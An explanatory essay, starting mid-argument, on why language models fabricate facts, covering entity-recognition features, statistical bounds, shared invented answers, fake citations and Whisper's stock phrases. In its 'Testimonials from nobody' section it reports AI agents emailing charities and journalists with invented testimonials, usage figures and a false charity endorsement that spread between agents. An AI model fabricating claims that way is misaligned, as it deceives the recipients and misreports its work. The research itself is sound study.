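This is good evidence that a model can settle on a type of filler before the specific filler. It may also explain how o3 wrote "outside of ChatGPT", since a model that combines a slot with features of the surrounding text could adapt a stock form to the conversation. Nobody has traced that answer, though. Cheng and colleagues studied single facts, so their results don't show that a model lays out a whole biography in advance. They also point out that the same process sometimes produces a correct answer by luck, as when a model places the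 chemist in Paris and happens to be right.

### Why does the model answer at all?

Part of the reason seems to be that models have internal signals for whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found these signals in Google's Gemma 2 models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, few of which are active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active almost only for known items and another almost only for unknown ones. The second was active for made-up items such as the player Wilson Brown, the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

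These features affect whether the model answers. Strengthening the unknown-item feature in the smallest chat model made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items. Removing the feature's influence from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-item feature had a smaller effect on average, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

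The features also affect how much the model uses the name. Certain parts of the model carry facts from a name to the place where the answer will appear, and they draw less on an unknown name than on a known one. Strengthening the unknown-item feature reduced their use of the name even when the item was famous. When little information comes from the name, the model still has the question, which specifies a kind of person and a slot. That is enough for it to fill the slot with a default, although these experiments mostly measured whether the model answered, not what it made up.

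*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the chat format, Haiku continued with "Pickleball". Asked the same thing as a chat assistant, it replied with an apology and a statement that it could find no record of him. Tracing the second response showed that features related to sport still promoted naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features, which are active by default in a chat, outweighed them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answered basketball. When the researchers artificially activated those known-person features for Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

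Haiku also made this sort of mistake without interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not help write. Some of the known-person features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku refused to answer. It apparently had enough information to recognise Karpathy's name but not to identify a paper of his, and it gave a title that suited a researcher in his field.

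Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they work with a simplified copy of the model, get satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and often have to change features by much more than the features vary naturally. For example, activating the unfamiliar-name features alone did not make Haiku refuse to answer the question about Jordan.

Failed recognition explains why Haiku answered the question about Karpathy, but not why it named a famous paper on deep learning rather than something unrelated. Scripts can explain that choice, so the two accounts compete only if someone claims that scripts also cause the model to answer in the first place. The experiments with Batkin count against that claim, because the features that promote naming a sport were active whether Haiku answered or refused.

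### Errors that statistics would predict anyway

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account that does not mention names, genres or scripts. It argues that pretraining produces false statements for ordinary statistical reasons, and that later training fails to remove them because most tests reward guessing.

The first half of the argument treats any language model as a classifier. Divide all plausible statements into valid ones (V) and errors (E). Call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise call it an error. Then test this classifier on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. If it is wrong at a rate err_iiv (for "is it valid?"), the rate at which the model itself generates errors satisfies

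err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold, and it is normally small after pretraining. When there are far more ways to be wrong than right, |V|/|E| is small too. When both terms are small, if the classifier is wrong 20% of the time, the model generates errors at least about 40% of the time.

Birthdays are a hard case for the classifier, because no pattern connects a person's name to the right date. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method of estimating how much a sample has missed from the share of things seen in it once. *Calibrated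 Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, proved an earlier version that left out prompts and the option of saying "I don't know".

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model tuned to score well should always guess. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model in advance how confident it should be before answering, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, where t is the required confidence. At t = 0.9 a mistake loses nine points, and the same guess earns 0.1 − 0.9 × 9, or −8 points, on average. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly argues that training on human preferences can reward a plausible invention over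 an honest admission of ignorance, because people often prefer confident, fluent answers.

Most of this is compatible with scripts. The proof starts with a set of plausible statements and shows that some of the model's output will be false. It assumes that the false statements will be plausible, and scripts are one explanation of why they are. In the theorem about birthdays, every answer in the set is equally likely to be correct, so this is like a slot with no default. A calibrated model would spread its guesses evenly across those answers. The theorem does not cover Falkbjerg's birthplace, where one answer is much more likely than the rest.

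Kalai and colleagues argue that models make things up because they fit the distribution of language as a whole, and that writing one word at a time is no more significant than the fact that people speak one word at a time. They reject an idea that people might associate with scripts, that a model makes up a date because it has already begun "Adam Kalai was born on" and must continue, whether it has a date or not. The script hypothesis is consistent with their argument. The biography of Falkbjerg went word by word for ease of explanation, but a model that produced the whole text at once could fill the same slots with the same defaults.

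Kalai and colleagues also describe errors that scripts don't explain. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. They attribute this to the model being poorly suited to the task, partly because language models process chunks of words and not letters. Models also repeat falsehoods that were common in their training data. These can be as stable as a default filler, so a repeated false answer is not in itself evidence of a script.

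### Do the comparisons with human memory hold up?

Two groups have given language models versions of the word-list test in which people falsely remember "sleep" after studying *bed*, *rest* and *dream*. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) showed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 eight lists of 15 words, then asked whether various words had been on them. It recognised every listed word, but it also accepted 11.4% of the unlisted theme words, compared with 5.3% of other unlisted words. Two smaller open models, from the Llama and Mistral families, rejected every theme word.

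De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, tested six open models with 12 lists and 30 variations of the instructions. They cite a figure of about 70% for how often people wrongly recognise the theme words. The models did so much less often:

| Model | Theme words wrongly accepted | Unrelated words wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
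| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |

The high figure for the smaller Qwen model is not a false-memory effect, because the model accepted unrelated words just as often. Only the smaller Gemma and Llama models made the human error to a noticeable degree.

The word lists were in the prompt, so the model could consult every word as it answered. A person who could still see the list would also do well, as the Bayesian formula predicts for a nearly perfect trace. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the comparison with human memory than it first appears. Fabricated biographies depend on what the model retained from pretraining, where the trace may be faint or absent. The word-list tests don't measure that, so they provide little evidence for or against the script hypothesis.

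Another experiment by Cao and colleagues comes closer to showing how details might move between biographies. They gave GPT-4.1 a long list of made-up objects paired with made-up locations, then asked about both the original pairs and new combinations of the same items. When each item belonged to one pair, the model wrongly accepted 16.9% of the new combinations. When each belonged to 20 pairs, it accepted 52.5%, though it still recognised nearly all the original pairs. So a model can mistake a new combination of familiar items for a fact, at least when the items appear in its prompt. The researchers caution that similar behaviour does not show a shared mechanism, since quite different models of memory can produce the same errors.

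Philosophers have raised a broader objection to borrowing terms from psychology. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that none of the popular metaphors "hallucinating", "confabulating" and "bullshitting" helps anyone understand why chatbots get facts wrong. In their view, a metaphor is useful when people can map something they understand onto something they don't. It fails if the two things are too different, nobody has a workable mapping, or the supposedly familiar thing is itself unclear.

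Scripts meet the mapping requirement better than the other two. A slot corresponds to a position in the text, a default to a filler with high probability, and a memory trace to whatever the model learned about the individual. The similarity is only partial, because Bower's students had read about John's visit to the doctor and forgot some of the details, whereas o3 had no laptop to misremember. In that respect, o3 was closer to someone inventing testimony about a robbery, though no intention to deceive has been established. Schemas aren't entirely clear either, since psychologists have long argued over how much of human memory they account for.

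The hypothesis doesn't need the comparison, because it can be stated as P(birthplace | chemists like this one), without reference to memory, belief or intention. Pantsar and Fabry's own description of chatbot mistakes is similar, in that they expect mistakes where content fits poorly with the general patterns the model has detected.

### Splitting the form from the fillers

The same approach gives a way to separate what a script fixes from what it leaves open. Take many answers to one prompt and ignore differences of wording. Let O be an answer, S the script it follows and F the fillers in its slots. The chain rule for entropy says that the entropy of two things together is the entropy of the first plus the entropy that remains in the second once the first is known. Since each answer follows only one script, knowing O also tells us S, so

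H(O) = H(O, S) = H(S) + H(O | S)

Once the script is known, the fillers determine the rest of the answer, so H(O | S) is the same as H(F | S). That gives

H(output) = H(script) + H(fillers given script)

If a model writes ten biographies of Falkbjerg that follow the same script and differ only in birthplace, the script has probability 1 and contributes −1 × ln 1 = 0 nats of entropy. Each of the ten birthplaces has probability 1/10, so the birthplaces contribute −10 × 0.1 × ln 0.1 = 2.30 nats. If all ten biographies say Copenhagen, the birthplace also contributes 0 nats, and the total is 0.

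A refusal also counts as a script. If seven answers are biographies with seven different birthplaces and three are the same refusal, the scripts contribute 0.61 nats of entropy. Only the biographies include a birthplace, so the fillers contribute 0.7 × ln 7, or 1.36 nats, for a total of 1.97 nats.

A longer biography doesn't necessarily have higher entropy. If a model always pairs a birthplace of Copenhagen with the University of Copenhagen, and Aarhus with Aarhus University, then the university adds no entropy beyond that of the birthplace. If the birthplace determines the other invented facts too, a biography with six of them varies no more than one with the birthplace alone.

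Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. It answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of them wrong. All three answers have the same form, so the form contributes zero entropy. The dates all differ, so they contribute ln 3, or 1.10 nats, the maximum for three answers. Small samples can also miss variation when one answer dominates. A model that says Copenhagen 90% of the time will say it ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

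The equation holds for any text, true or false, so it is no evidence that models work in two stages. Someone also has to decide what counts as form. A sentence about a Nobel Prize could be a filler in the "prizes" slot or an optional part of the script, and moving it from one to the other changes the two terms but not their sum. The split is useful because it makes the hypothesis's predictions easier to state:

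| Situation | Variation in form | Variation in fillers when the question is repeated | Fillers when only the name changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the fact | Low | Low | Change with the person |
| It doesn't, and many fillers fit equally well (varying fabrication) | Low | High | Vary without regard to the person |
| It doesn't, and one filler fits best (stable fabrication) | Low | Low | Mostly stay the same |

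Changing the name in a question might separate a known fact from a stable fabrication. Repeating the question can't, because the answer stays the same in both cases. If Copenhagen is the model's default birthplace for Danish chemists, the model should also give it for other Danish chemists it doesn't know. This test would miss the overconfident guesses that Zucchet and colleagues observed if each name consistently triggers a particular wrong detail, because those guesses would differ from person to person, as facts do. The test would also wrongly flag correct answers about the many Danish chemists who were born in Copenhagen.

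Whether a fabrication varies or stays stable across samples also depends on the sampling settings. With the probabilities given earlier for Falkbjerg's birthplace, the entropy is 1.09 nats at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, Copenhagen's share rises from 60% to about 86%, and the entropy falls to 0.53 nats. The answers agree much more often at the lower temperature, even though the model has no more information about her.

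The hypothesis leads to three predictions, and results that contradict them would count against it. If a description of an unknown person points to one dominant city, the birthdays a model invents should vary more than the birthplaces. Otherwise, slots would explain little about how fabrications vary. Changing "Danish" to "Norwegian" in the description should replace Copenhagen with a Norwegian city, probably Oslo. Accounts of unknown people should also keep their usual form even when all the facts are missing. If the form broke down too, the model would not be completing a script.

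## Do fabricated outputs follow genre scripts?

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text. If they fill empty slots with whatever usually goes there, they should often agree about things that do not exist. To measure this agreement, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Imagination*, had one model write a multiple-choice question about a made-up concept and mark one of its four options as correct, then gave the question to another model in a fresh session.

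Meta's Llama 3 8B generated one of the questions, about the "Fractal Permeability of QuarkNodes". Its premise was that this quantity is directly proportional to the square of a particle's angular momentum, and the task was to choose how it relates to energy density: directly proportional, inversely proportional, inversely proportional to the square, or independent. Llama marked "directly proportional" as the correct answer. The quantity is invented, so no option is physically correct, but someone who remembers school textbooks would probably pick the same one.

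### Agreement about things that do not exist

Thirteen models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families each wrote 40 questions on each of 17 college subjects, 8,840 in total. Half were direct questions, for which the model invented a concept and a question in one step. The other half were context questions, for which the model first wrote a textbook paragraph about an invented concept and then a question that the paragraph could answer. The answering model never saw the paragraph, and the researchers shuffled the answer options.

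Random guessing would match the marked answer 25% of the time. The models matched it on 54% of direct questions and 86% of context questions. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the intended answer, they recognised it on 39% of direct questions and 81% of context questions. On direct questions, models usually did best with their own questions and those of closely related models.

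The scores leave out questions that a model declined to answer. Claude 3 Opus answered only 44% of direct questions but 87% of context questions, so when a model wrote a paragraph first, other models were more willing to answer its questions and better at answering them.

Zhou and colleagues looked for simpler explanations. Question writers sometimes make the correct option the longest, and most of these models did so in more than half of their context questions. In direct questions, the correct option was only slightly more likely to be the longest. Always choosing the longest option would therefore beat chance on context questions but fall well short of 86%.

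They also checked whether the correct option was just the most predictable text. They used four open models to measure each option's perplexity, which is lower for text the model finds more predictable. Each option was scored as a reply to the question, without the other three options in the prompt. The correct option had the lowest perplexity for about a third of direct questions and roughly half of context questions. The models must therefore have gained a lot from comparing the options.

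Under the script hypothesis, a default filler should be the most likely text in its slot, yet on direct questions the most likely option matched the marked answer only slightly more often than chance. Perplexity also depends on wording, so it is an imperfect guide to which filler a model would choose. Still, much of the 54% may reflect skill at spotting which option the question writer had in mind. The evidence for shared defaults is better on context questions, which reveal more about the invented concept.

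Three AI researchers tried 340 of the questions and scored well below every model, especially on context questions. Three people is a small sample, and nobody is an expert in all 17 subjects, but their scores suggest that the clues are not obvious to people. When a model wrote five questions in a row, other models found the later ones easier, and they also found longer questions easier. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's text becomes more predictable to other models as it writes more, though they acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation.

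The same experiment with short stories gave a different result. One question asked whether the message Sarah found in an antique locket was map coordinates, an old photograph, a secret code or a heartfelt apology, and the correct answer was a secret code. Models answered correctly 54% of the time when the question's writer had not produced a story first and 58% when it had. Perhaps the story helped so little because a locket can hold almost anything, while the properties of a scientific concept usually depend on one another. That would fit the idea that some slots have far more suitable fillers than others.

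The older models, such as GPT-2 and others from before ChatGPT, scored at or barely above chance, even though one of them, GPT-NeoX, has 20 billion parameters. The base version of Mistral 7B, which is smaller than GPT-NeoX and has had no post-training, did about as well as the chat version. Zhou and colleagues therefore suspect that the agreement comes from newer models' pretraining text, much of which is secret. However, older models also do badly on multiple-choice tests about real subjects, so they may just have had trouble with the format.

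Some of the questions that the researchers intended to be imaginary involved real things. One asked which chemical element is most likely to undergo quantum tunnelling, a real phenomenon.

There appears to be no direct replication with newer models. The closest later work is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compares models' mistakes on real test questions. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Shared misconceptions or a tempting wrong option could also cause this agreement, so it isn't specific evidence that models follow scripts.

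Fiction better shows what models write when they have no options to choose from. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that in the most repetitive models, the most common character name appeared 30 to 75 times in a set of 200 stories. One method of reducing the repetition lowered this to between 3 and 13. Even then, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 used the same surnames, with Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Vane in Gemini's stories and Elian Voss and Elian Vane in Qwen's.

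Thousands of surnames would suit a character in a story, so a slot can have a strong default even when many fillers fit equally well. Invented character names aren't fabrications in the sense used here, because a story makes no claim of fact. But OpenAI's speech-recognition program Whisper also writes stock phrases in transcripts that people expect to be accurate.

### References with every slot filled

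Academic references are a convenient genre for studying fabrication because they have obvious slots and researchers can check whether the cited publication exists. The slots are the authors, title, journal or conference, year and often a DOI (a code that identifies the publication).

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) searched bibliographic databases for the titles of 24,518 references and could not find 55.4% of them. References to real papers gave the right journal 97.1% of the time and the right year 95.8% of the time, but the complete author list only 51.7% of the time. The wrong lists typically began with the correct first author and continued with invented co-authors. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) also reports that authors were the least accurate part of computer science references in every model tested.

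A likely reason is that people often refer to a paper by its first author and "et al.", so that name appears in training data much more often than the others. If so, a single reference can combine facts the model learned with fillers for those it didn't, much as Bower's students combined sentences they had read with actions from the script.

*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) came close to testing the previous section's prediction that accounts should keep their usual form even when the facts are missing. The researchers gave four models 144 questions about research evidence and asked for a paragraph with references. In one condition, the references had to come from a recent period, typically five years long. Models know less about recent papers, and the share of references that the researchers' software could verify fell from 38.1% to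 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. The references were still well formed, and no model had more than 2.6% of its references outside the required period.

This supports the prediction only weakly, because the prompt told the models which fields to include, so their neat references could be a result of following instructions. The software also left many references unresolved. When the researchers checked 35 of these by hand, 16 were fabricated, four were real and 15 remained unclear.

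Zhao and colleagues describe several patterns in the false references. Models combined surnames of researchers in the right field into author lists that no real paper has, and attributed papers to well-known journals that never published them. Some titles were close paraphrases of real ones. The researchers don't say how common each pattern was.

Fabricated references in published work show similar patterns. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes one that paired a real title, venue and DOI with several prominent scholars in computing education, who had not written the paper or anything else together that year. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked the references in 50 survey papers about AI and calls such combinations chimeric. One reference named a real method, ContrastiveMix, but credited it to a paper on understanding speech by Lin, Chen and Liu. The real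 paper is about information retrieval and is by Do, Lee and Hwang.

Chimeric references seem to borrow from particular real papers, while other fabricated references seem to use only generic filler. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 fabricated references from papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He judged that 66 had nothing in common with any real work, including one by "John Smith and Jane Doe". Another was published with the placeholder "Firstname Lastname" still in place of an author. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, found a reference to a paper by "Alex Brown and James Wilson" in the equally generic *Journal of Software Engineering*.

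It is unclear which kind of filler is more common. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models and found that only 6% of the references that failed verification bore no detectable resemblance to a real publication. Naser used a computed similarity score, while Ansari classified every reference himself. Ansari's examples had also got past the papers' authors and reviewers, and references with obviously strange titles would be less likely to get that far.

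Not every false reference comes from filling in a script. Ansari found one of his examples in an earlier paper's reference list, so a model might have learned it as a real reference. When Xu and colleagues tested xAI's Grok 4 Fast, every reference it gave for artificial intelligence was invalid, and it had made most of them by combining parts of example papers in the prompt. İlter points out that an author working from memory, or a faulty reference manager, could make some of the same mistakes as a language model.

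Software that checks references can also wrongly flag real ones. İlter originally reported that 17% of the references in the 50 surveys could not be traced. Most of these cases turned out to be errors in reading PDF files, and the corrected count was 13 fabricated references out of 9,012, or 0.14%.

### Missing events in real lives

A life story has more room for surprises than a reference, which is short and formulaic. *Critical Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models could guess a missing event in the life of someone they had probably never encountered. The aim was to help historians imagine what archives had left out, especially about people the archives had neglected.

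The researchers used a digital collection of Black writing and thought, much of it never widely distributed. They searched the public training data of OLMo-2, a family of open models, and removed the documents and names that appeared there often, which left 156 little-known people. OpenAI's o3 read the documents about each person and drew up a timeline of one-sentence events, usually about six. The researchers then hid one event, gave a model its approximate dates and asked what had happened. They counted an answer as correct if a program rated its storyline similar enough to the real event, with a cut-off based on human judgements.

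Most models were right less than half the time. The best result was 59.7%, by OpenAI's GPT-5-chat, when the prompt also named the type of event. Such hints usually added between two and ten percentage points. Averaged over the models, accuracy depended strongly on the type of event:

| Type of missing event | Correct |
|---|---|
| Role, such as a position someone held | 44.8% |
| Relationship with another person | 41.4% |
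| Action | 37.8% |
| Observation | 36.2% |
| Thought or opinion | 24.9% |

Models also did better on events at the beginning of a timeline (45.0%) than at the end (33.7%). This is roughly what we'd expect if models followed scripts, because the post someone takes after training as a teacher is easier to guess than a change in their opinions, and early lives follow more of a pattern than later ones. However, three of the four OLMo-2 models did best on relationships rather than roles. The other models may have done better on roles because they had seen some of the biographical details in training, which the researchers couldn't check.

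The rest of the timeline also contains real evidence about the person, so a model can reason from that evidence without a script. The scores would be easier to interpret if we knew how often an event from someone else's life passed the same similarity test. Even so, the experiment shows that deliberately invented answers are often close to the truth. A reader who saw only the answers would have little reason to trust the correct ones more than the others.

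### Testimonials from nobody

The AI Village is a public project in which AI agents, each with a computer and internet access, work on shared goals. Over two weeks, four Claude models in the Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that most of the emails contained false statements. The models had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

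The emails promoted two products the agents had made, a tool for checking eligibility for benefits and a daily word puzzle. Promotional emails usually explain who already uses the product, what they think of it and how quickly it is growing. The agents had little to report, but they included these parts anyway. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using the puzzle as a warm-up activity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet provided testimonials from imaginary teachers and usage figures. In its written reasoning, it described the figures only as "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which identifies a slot and its purpose but no source for the numbers.

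The charity Heifer International had politely turned down the benefits tool, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity had "validated" it. They repeated and exaggerated this until Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool worldwide. The genre may explain why an endorsement appeared in the emails, but this particular endorsement grew out of a misreading that spread between agents.

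Some details didn't suit the genre. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to interest a games journalist in the puzzle by writing that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed it. Perhaps the phrase was left over from promoting the benefits tool.

Writing in the genre didn't always lead to fabrication either. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful, and the Claude models' emails about the puzzle were mostly accurate until the models had sent five or ten. GPT-5 also sent only seven but made up endorsements. These samples are too small to rank the models, and Gemini might have made things up too if it had sent more.

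Another explanation for the invented praise is that training may have rewarded models for appearing to succeed. This is hard to distinguish from script completion in promotional writing, where the usual content is flattering. A genre whose usual content is unflattering, such as an incident report, would be a better test. If models invented faults there as readily as they invented satisfied teachers, a learned tendency to appear successful would be a poor explanation.

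Tekofsky also suggests how o3 could come to treat a placeholder as fact. When o3 had to make a personal website without being told whose it was, it invented a person called Alex Doe. The agents keep notes, which they condense as the notes grow longer, and Tekofsky suspects that o3 sometimes drops the information that something was a placeholder.

### True accounts follow scripts too

Genuine references also have authors, a title and a year, and honest promotional emails also quote satisfied customers. The fact that a fabrication follows its genre's script is therefore weak evidence that the script produced it, and doesn't help detect it. Regularity is a warning sign only if fabrications are more regular than true texts of the same genre, preferably ones written by the same model on the same topic.

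Following a script doesn't guarantee that invented details will be less varied than real ones. Suppose that 60% of Danish chemists were born in Copenhagen. A model that has learned this proportion, but nothing about individual chemists, will write "Copenhagen" in 60% of its invented biographies if it samples at temperature 1, so the invented birthplaces will be as varied as the real ones. They will be less varied only if the model uses the most common filler more often than it occurs in reality, for instance because of a low temperature. Models do this with characters' names such as Kaelen Voss, which few real people have, but they may not do it with birthplaces or journals.

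Most of the work on citations, like the AI Village case, describes fabrications without comparing them with matched true texts. Zhou and colleagues didn't include questions about real concepts. Three of the studies compare true and false text from similar sources, but none measures exactly what is needed to test the script account.

The first is the work that defined confabulation as a storytelling impulse. Sui and colleagues measured the narrativity of replies in three collections of conversations, using a classifier trained on Reddit posts to estimate the probability that a text is a story. False replies had the highest average in all three:

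| Collection | Who wrote the false replies | False | Partly false | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older language models | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, on request | 0.655 | – | 0.638 |

The differences are small compared with the variation within each group. If the scores follow bell curves, narrativity would separate false replies from true ones with an AUROC of about 0.65 in FaithDial and BEGIN. In HaluEval, the AUROC would be about 0.53, which is barely better than guessing, and the upper quartile of narrativity scores was higher for true replies (0.768) than for false ones (0.759).

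Sui and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a reply is false from its narrativity score x:

P(false) = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.368 + 0.631x))

The probability that a reply is false or partly false rises from 62% at a narrativity of 0.2 to 71% at 0.8. That is a small change for a range that covers most of the replies, but with 43,842 replies, even a small effect is statistically significant. The total matches the three collections combined, in which 68% of replies were false or partly false, so guessing 68% every time would be nearly as accurate as predicting from narrativity.

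The table also shows that little of this evidence comes from spontaneous errors by language models. People wrote the replies in FaithDial, and researchers had ChatGPT write the false ones in HaluEval as examples of plausible falsehoods. Only BEGIN includes unprompted mistakes by models, and those models, such as GPT-2, are old and weak. Annotators called some of the true replies in FaithDial generic or uncooperative, and such replies leave little room for a story. Narrativity is also different from regularity, since a very original story could score as highly as a clichéd one.

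Xu and colleagues compared valid and invalid references from the same 13 models. The share of invalid references rose from 27.6% among those dated 2000 to 98.8% among those dated 2025. They also ran the same requests repeatedly and scored how often the same references recurred. The average score for valid references reached 0.58 in the most stable model, but the average for invalid ones never exceeded 0.23. The form stayed the same while the content changed, as one would expect if many titles would suit the same slot.

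Naser's study comes closest to a matched test. He collected 69,557 references from ten models and compared those he could confirm with those he couldn't. The unconfirmed references had slightly fewer authors (1.81 on average, against 2.07), used "et al." less often (5% against 22%) and were about a year more recent. No single feature of the text achieved an AUROC above 0.62, but a classifier that combined 27 of them reached 0.876. When Naser tested it on models left out of its training data, its AUROC averaged 0.834.

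These results suggest that invented references do look different, but they are questionable evidence that invented references are more regular. Naser estimates that 58.3% of the references he counted as hallucinated were probably real papers that narrowly missed his threshold for confirmation. The score he compared with that threshold depended partly on whether the authors and year matched, so incomplete author lists could themselves have caused some references to fail.

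The two groups also came from different mixtures of prompts. Half of the references on structural engineering were unconfirmed, compared with 26.6% of those on AI, and requests for recent work produced more failures than requests for classic work. Differences in topic and date could explain some of what the classifier detected. Naser also compared averages, but regularity is how much the references in each group resemble one another. A direct test would measure that resemblance separately for real and invented references that the same model gave for the same requests.

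## Can the regularity of the text expose a fabrication?

No published detector appears to measure regularity, meaning how closely an answer resembles a model's answers to other prompts of the same genre. The narrativity scores in the previous section measured how story-like a reply was, and Naser's classifier used features such as the number of authors. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compares a new detector with 16 others, and none of them was designed to measure regularity either. Some methods come close to measuring it, though, and the clearest success is in speech recognition.

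### Words over silence

In Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition program, an encoder converts the audio into numbers, and a decoder, which is a language model, writes the transcript from those numbers. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains the text Whisper invents much as the Bayesian account explains errors of memory. When the audio contains little or no evidence of words, the decoder relies on the language patterns it has learned and still writes fluent text.

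Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper on 301,317 recordings without speech, including animal sounds, machines, white noise and silence. Whisper produced text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of these outputs and "thanks for watching" 10.3%. The ten most common outputs accounted for just over half. Whisper also produced "subtitles by the amara org community", which suggests that it learned many of its stock phrases from video subtitles.

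The particular sound had little effect on which phrase Whisper made up. When the researchers cut or extended recordings, only 18% to 31% of the made-up phrases matched what Whisper had written for the original recording.

Barański and colleagues used the results to build a "bag of hallucinations", a list of phrases to delete from transcripts. Deleting every invented phrase could also remove real speech, such as "thank you", so they included a phrase only if Whisper had invented it more than four times and it was unlikely in ordinary English. They judged the second condition with a simple language model that estimates a phrase's probability from how often short runs of words occur. The log probability had to be below −10, which excluded "thank you" (−9.22) but not "thanks for watching" (−13.32). Of the ten most common inventions, only "thanks for watching" and "thank you for watching" qualified,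 and together they made up 12.9% of all inventions. Zolkepli counts 294 phrases in the published bag.

To clean a transcript, a program first removes loops, in which Whisper repeats the same words, and then deletes any phrase that is in the bag. The researchers tested this on clips of speech with other sounds added before or after. None of these sounds had been used to build the bag. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% if Whisper adds enough words.

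| Processing | Word error rate, added sounds separate from speech | Word error rate, noise also overlapping speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104.8% | 112.0% |
| Delete loops and bag phrases | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Remove audio without speech first | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| Both | 6.5% | 9.4% |

Some of this improvement comes from removing loops rather than stock phrases. Before any processing, about 71% of the detected inventions contained loops and 47% contained phrases from the bag, but the researchers report only the combined effect of removing both. They also report that no detected inventions remained after the clean-up. This was inevitable because they had used the same loop test and list of phrases to detect the inventions.

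Deleting phrases works here because the correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty, so any phrase Whisper writes for one is false, however natural it sounds. But the presenter in a real video may have said the same phrase at the end.

Zolkepli merged the bag with other public lists to get 40,891 phrases in 100 languages, then compared them with Whisper's output on real recordings that had previously made it fail. When a voice detector had found no speech, 53.6% of the transcripts from Whisper large-v3 and 72.1% of those from a smaller version exactly matched a phrase on the list. For clips with speech, about 18% to 22% still matched. Suppose one clip in ten has no speech, and the match rates are 53.6% for those clips and 20% for the rest. Then only 0.0536 / (0.0536 + 0.18), or 23%, of the matching transcripts would come from clips without speech. Some of the others might also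 be wrong, but deleting every matching transcript would probably remove a lot of real speech.

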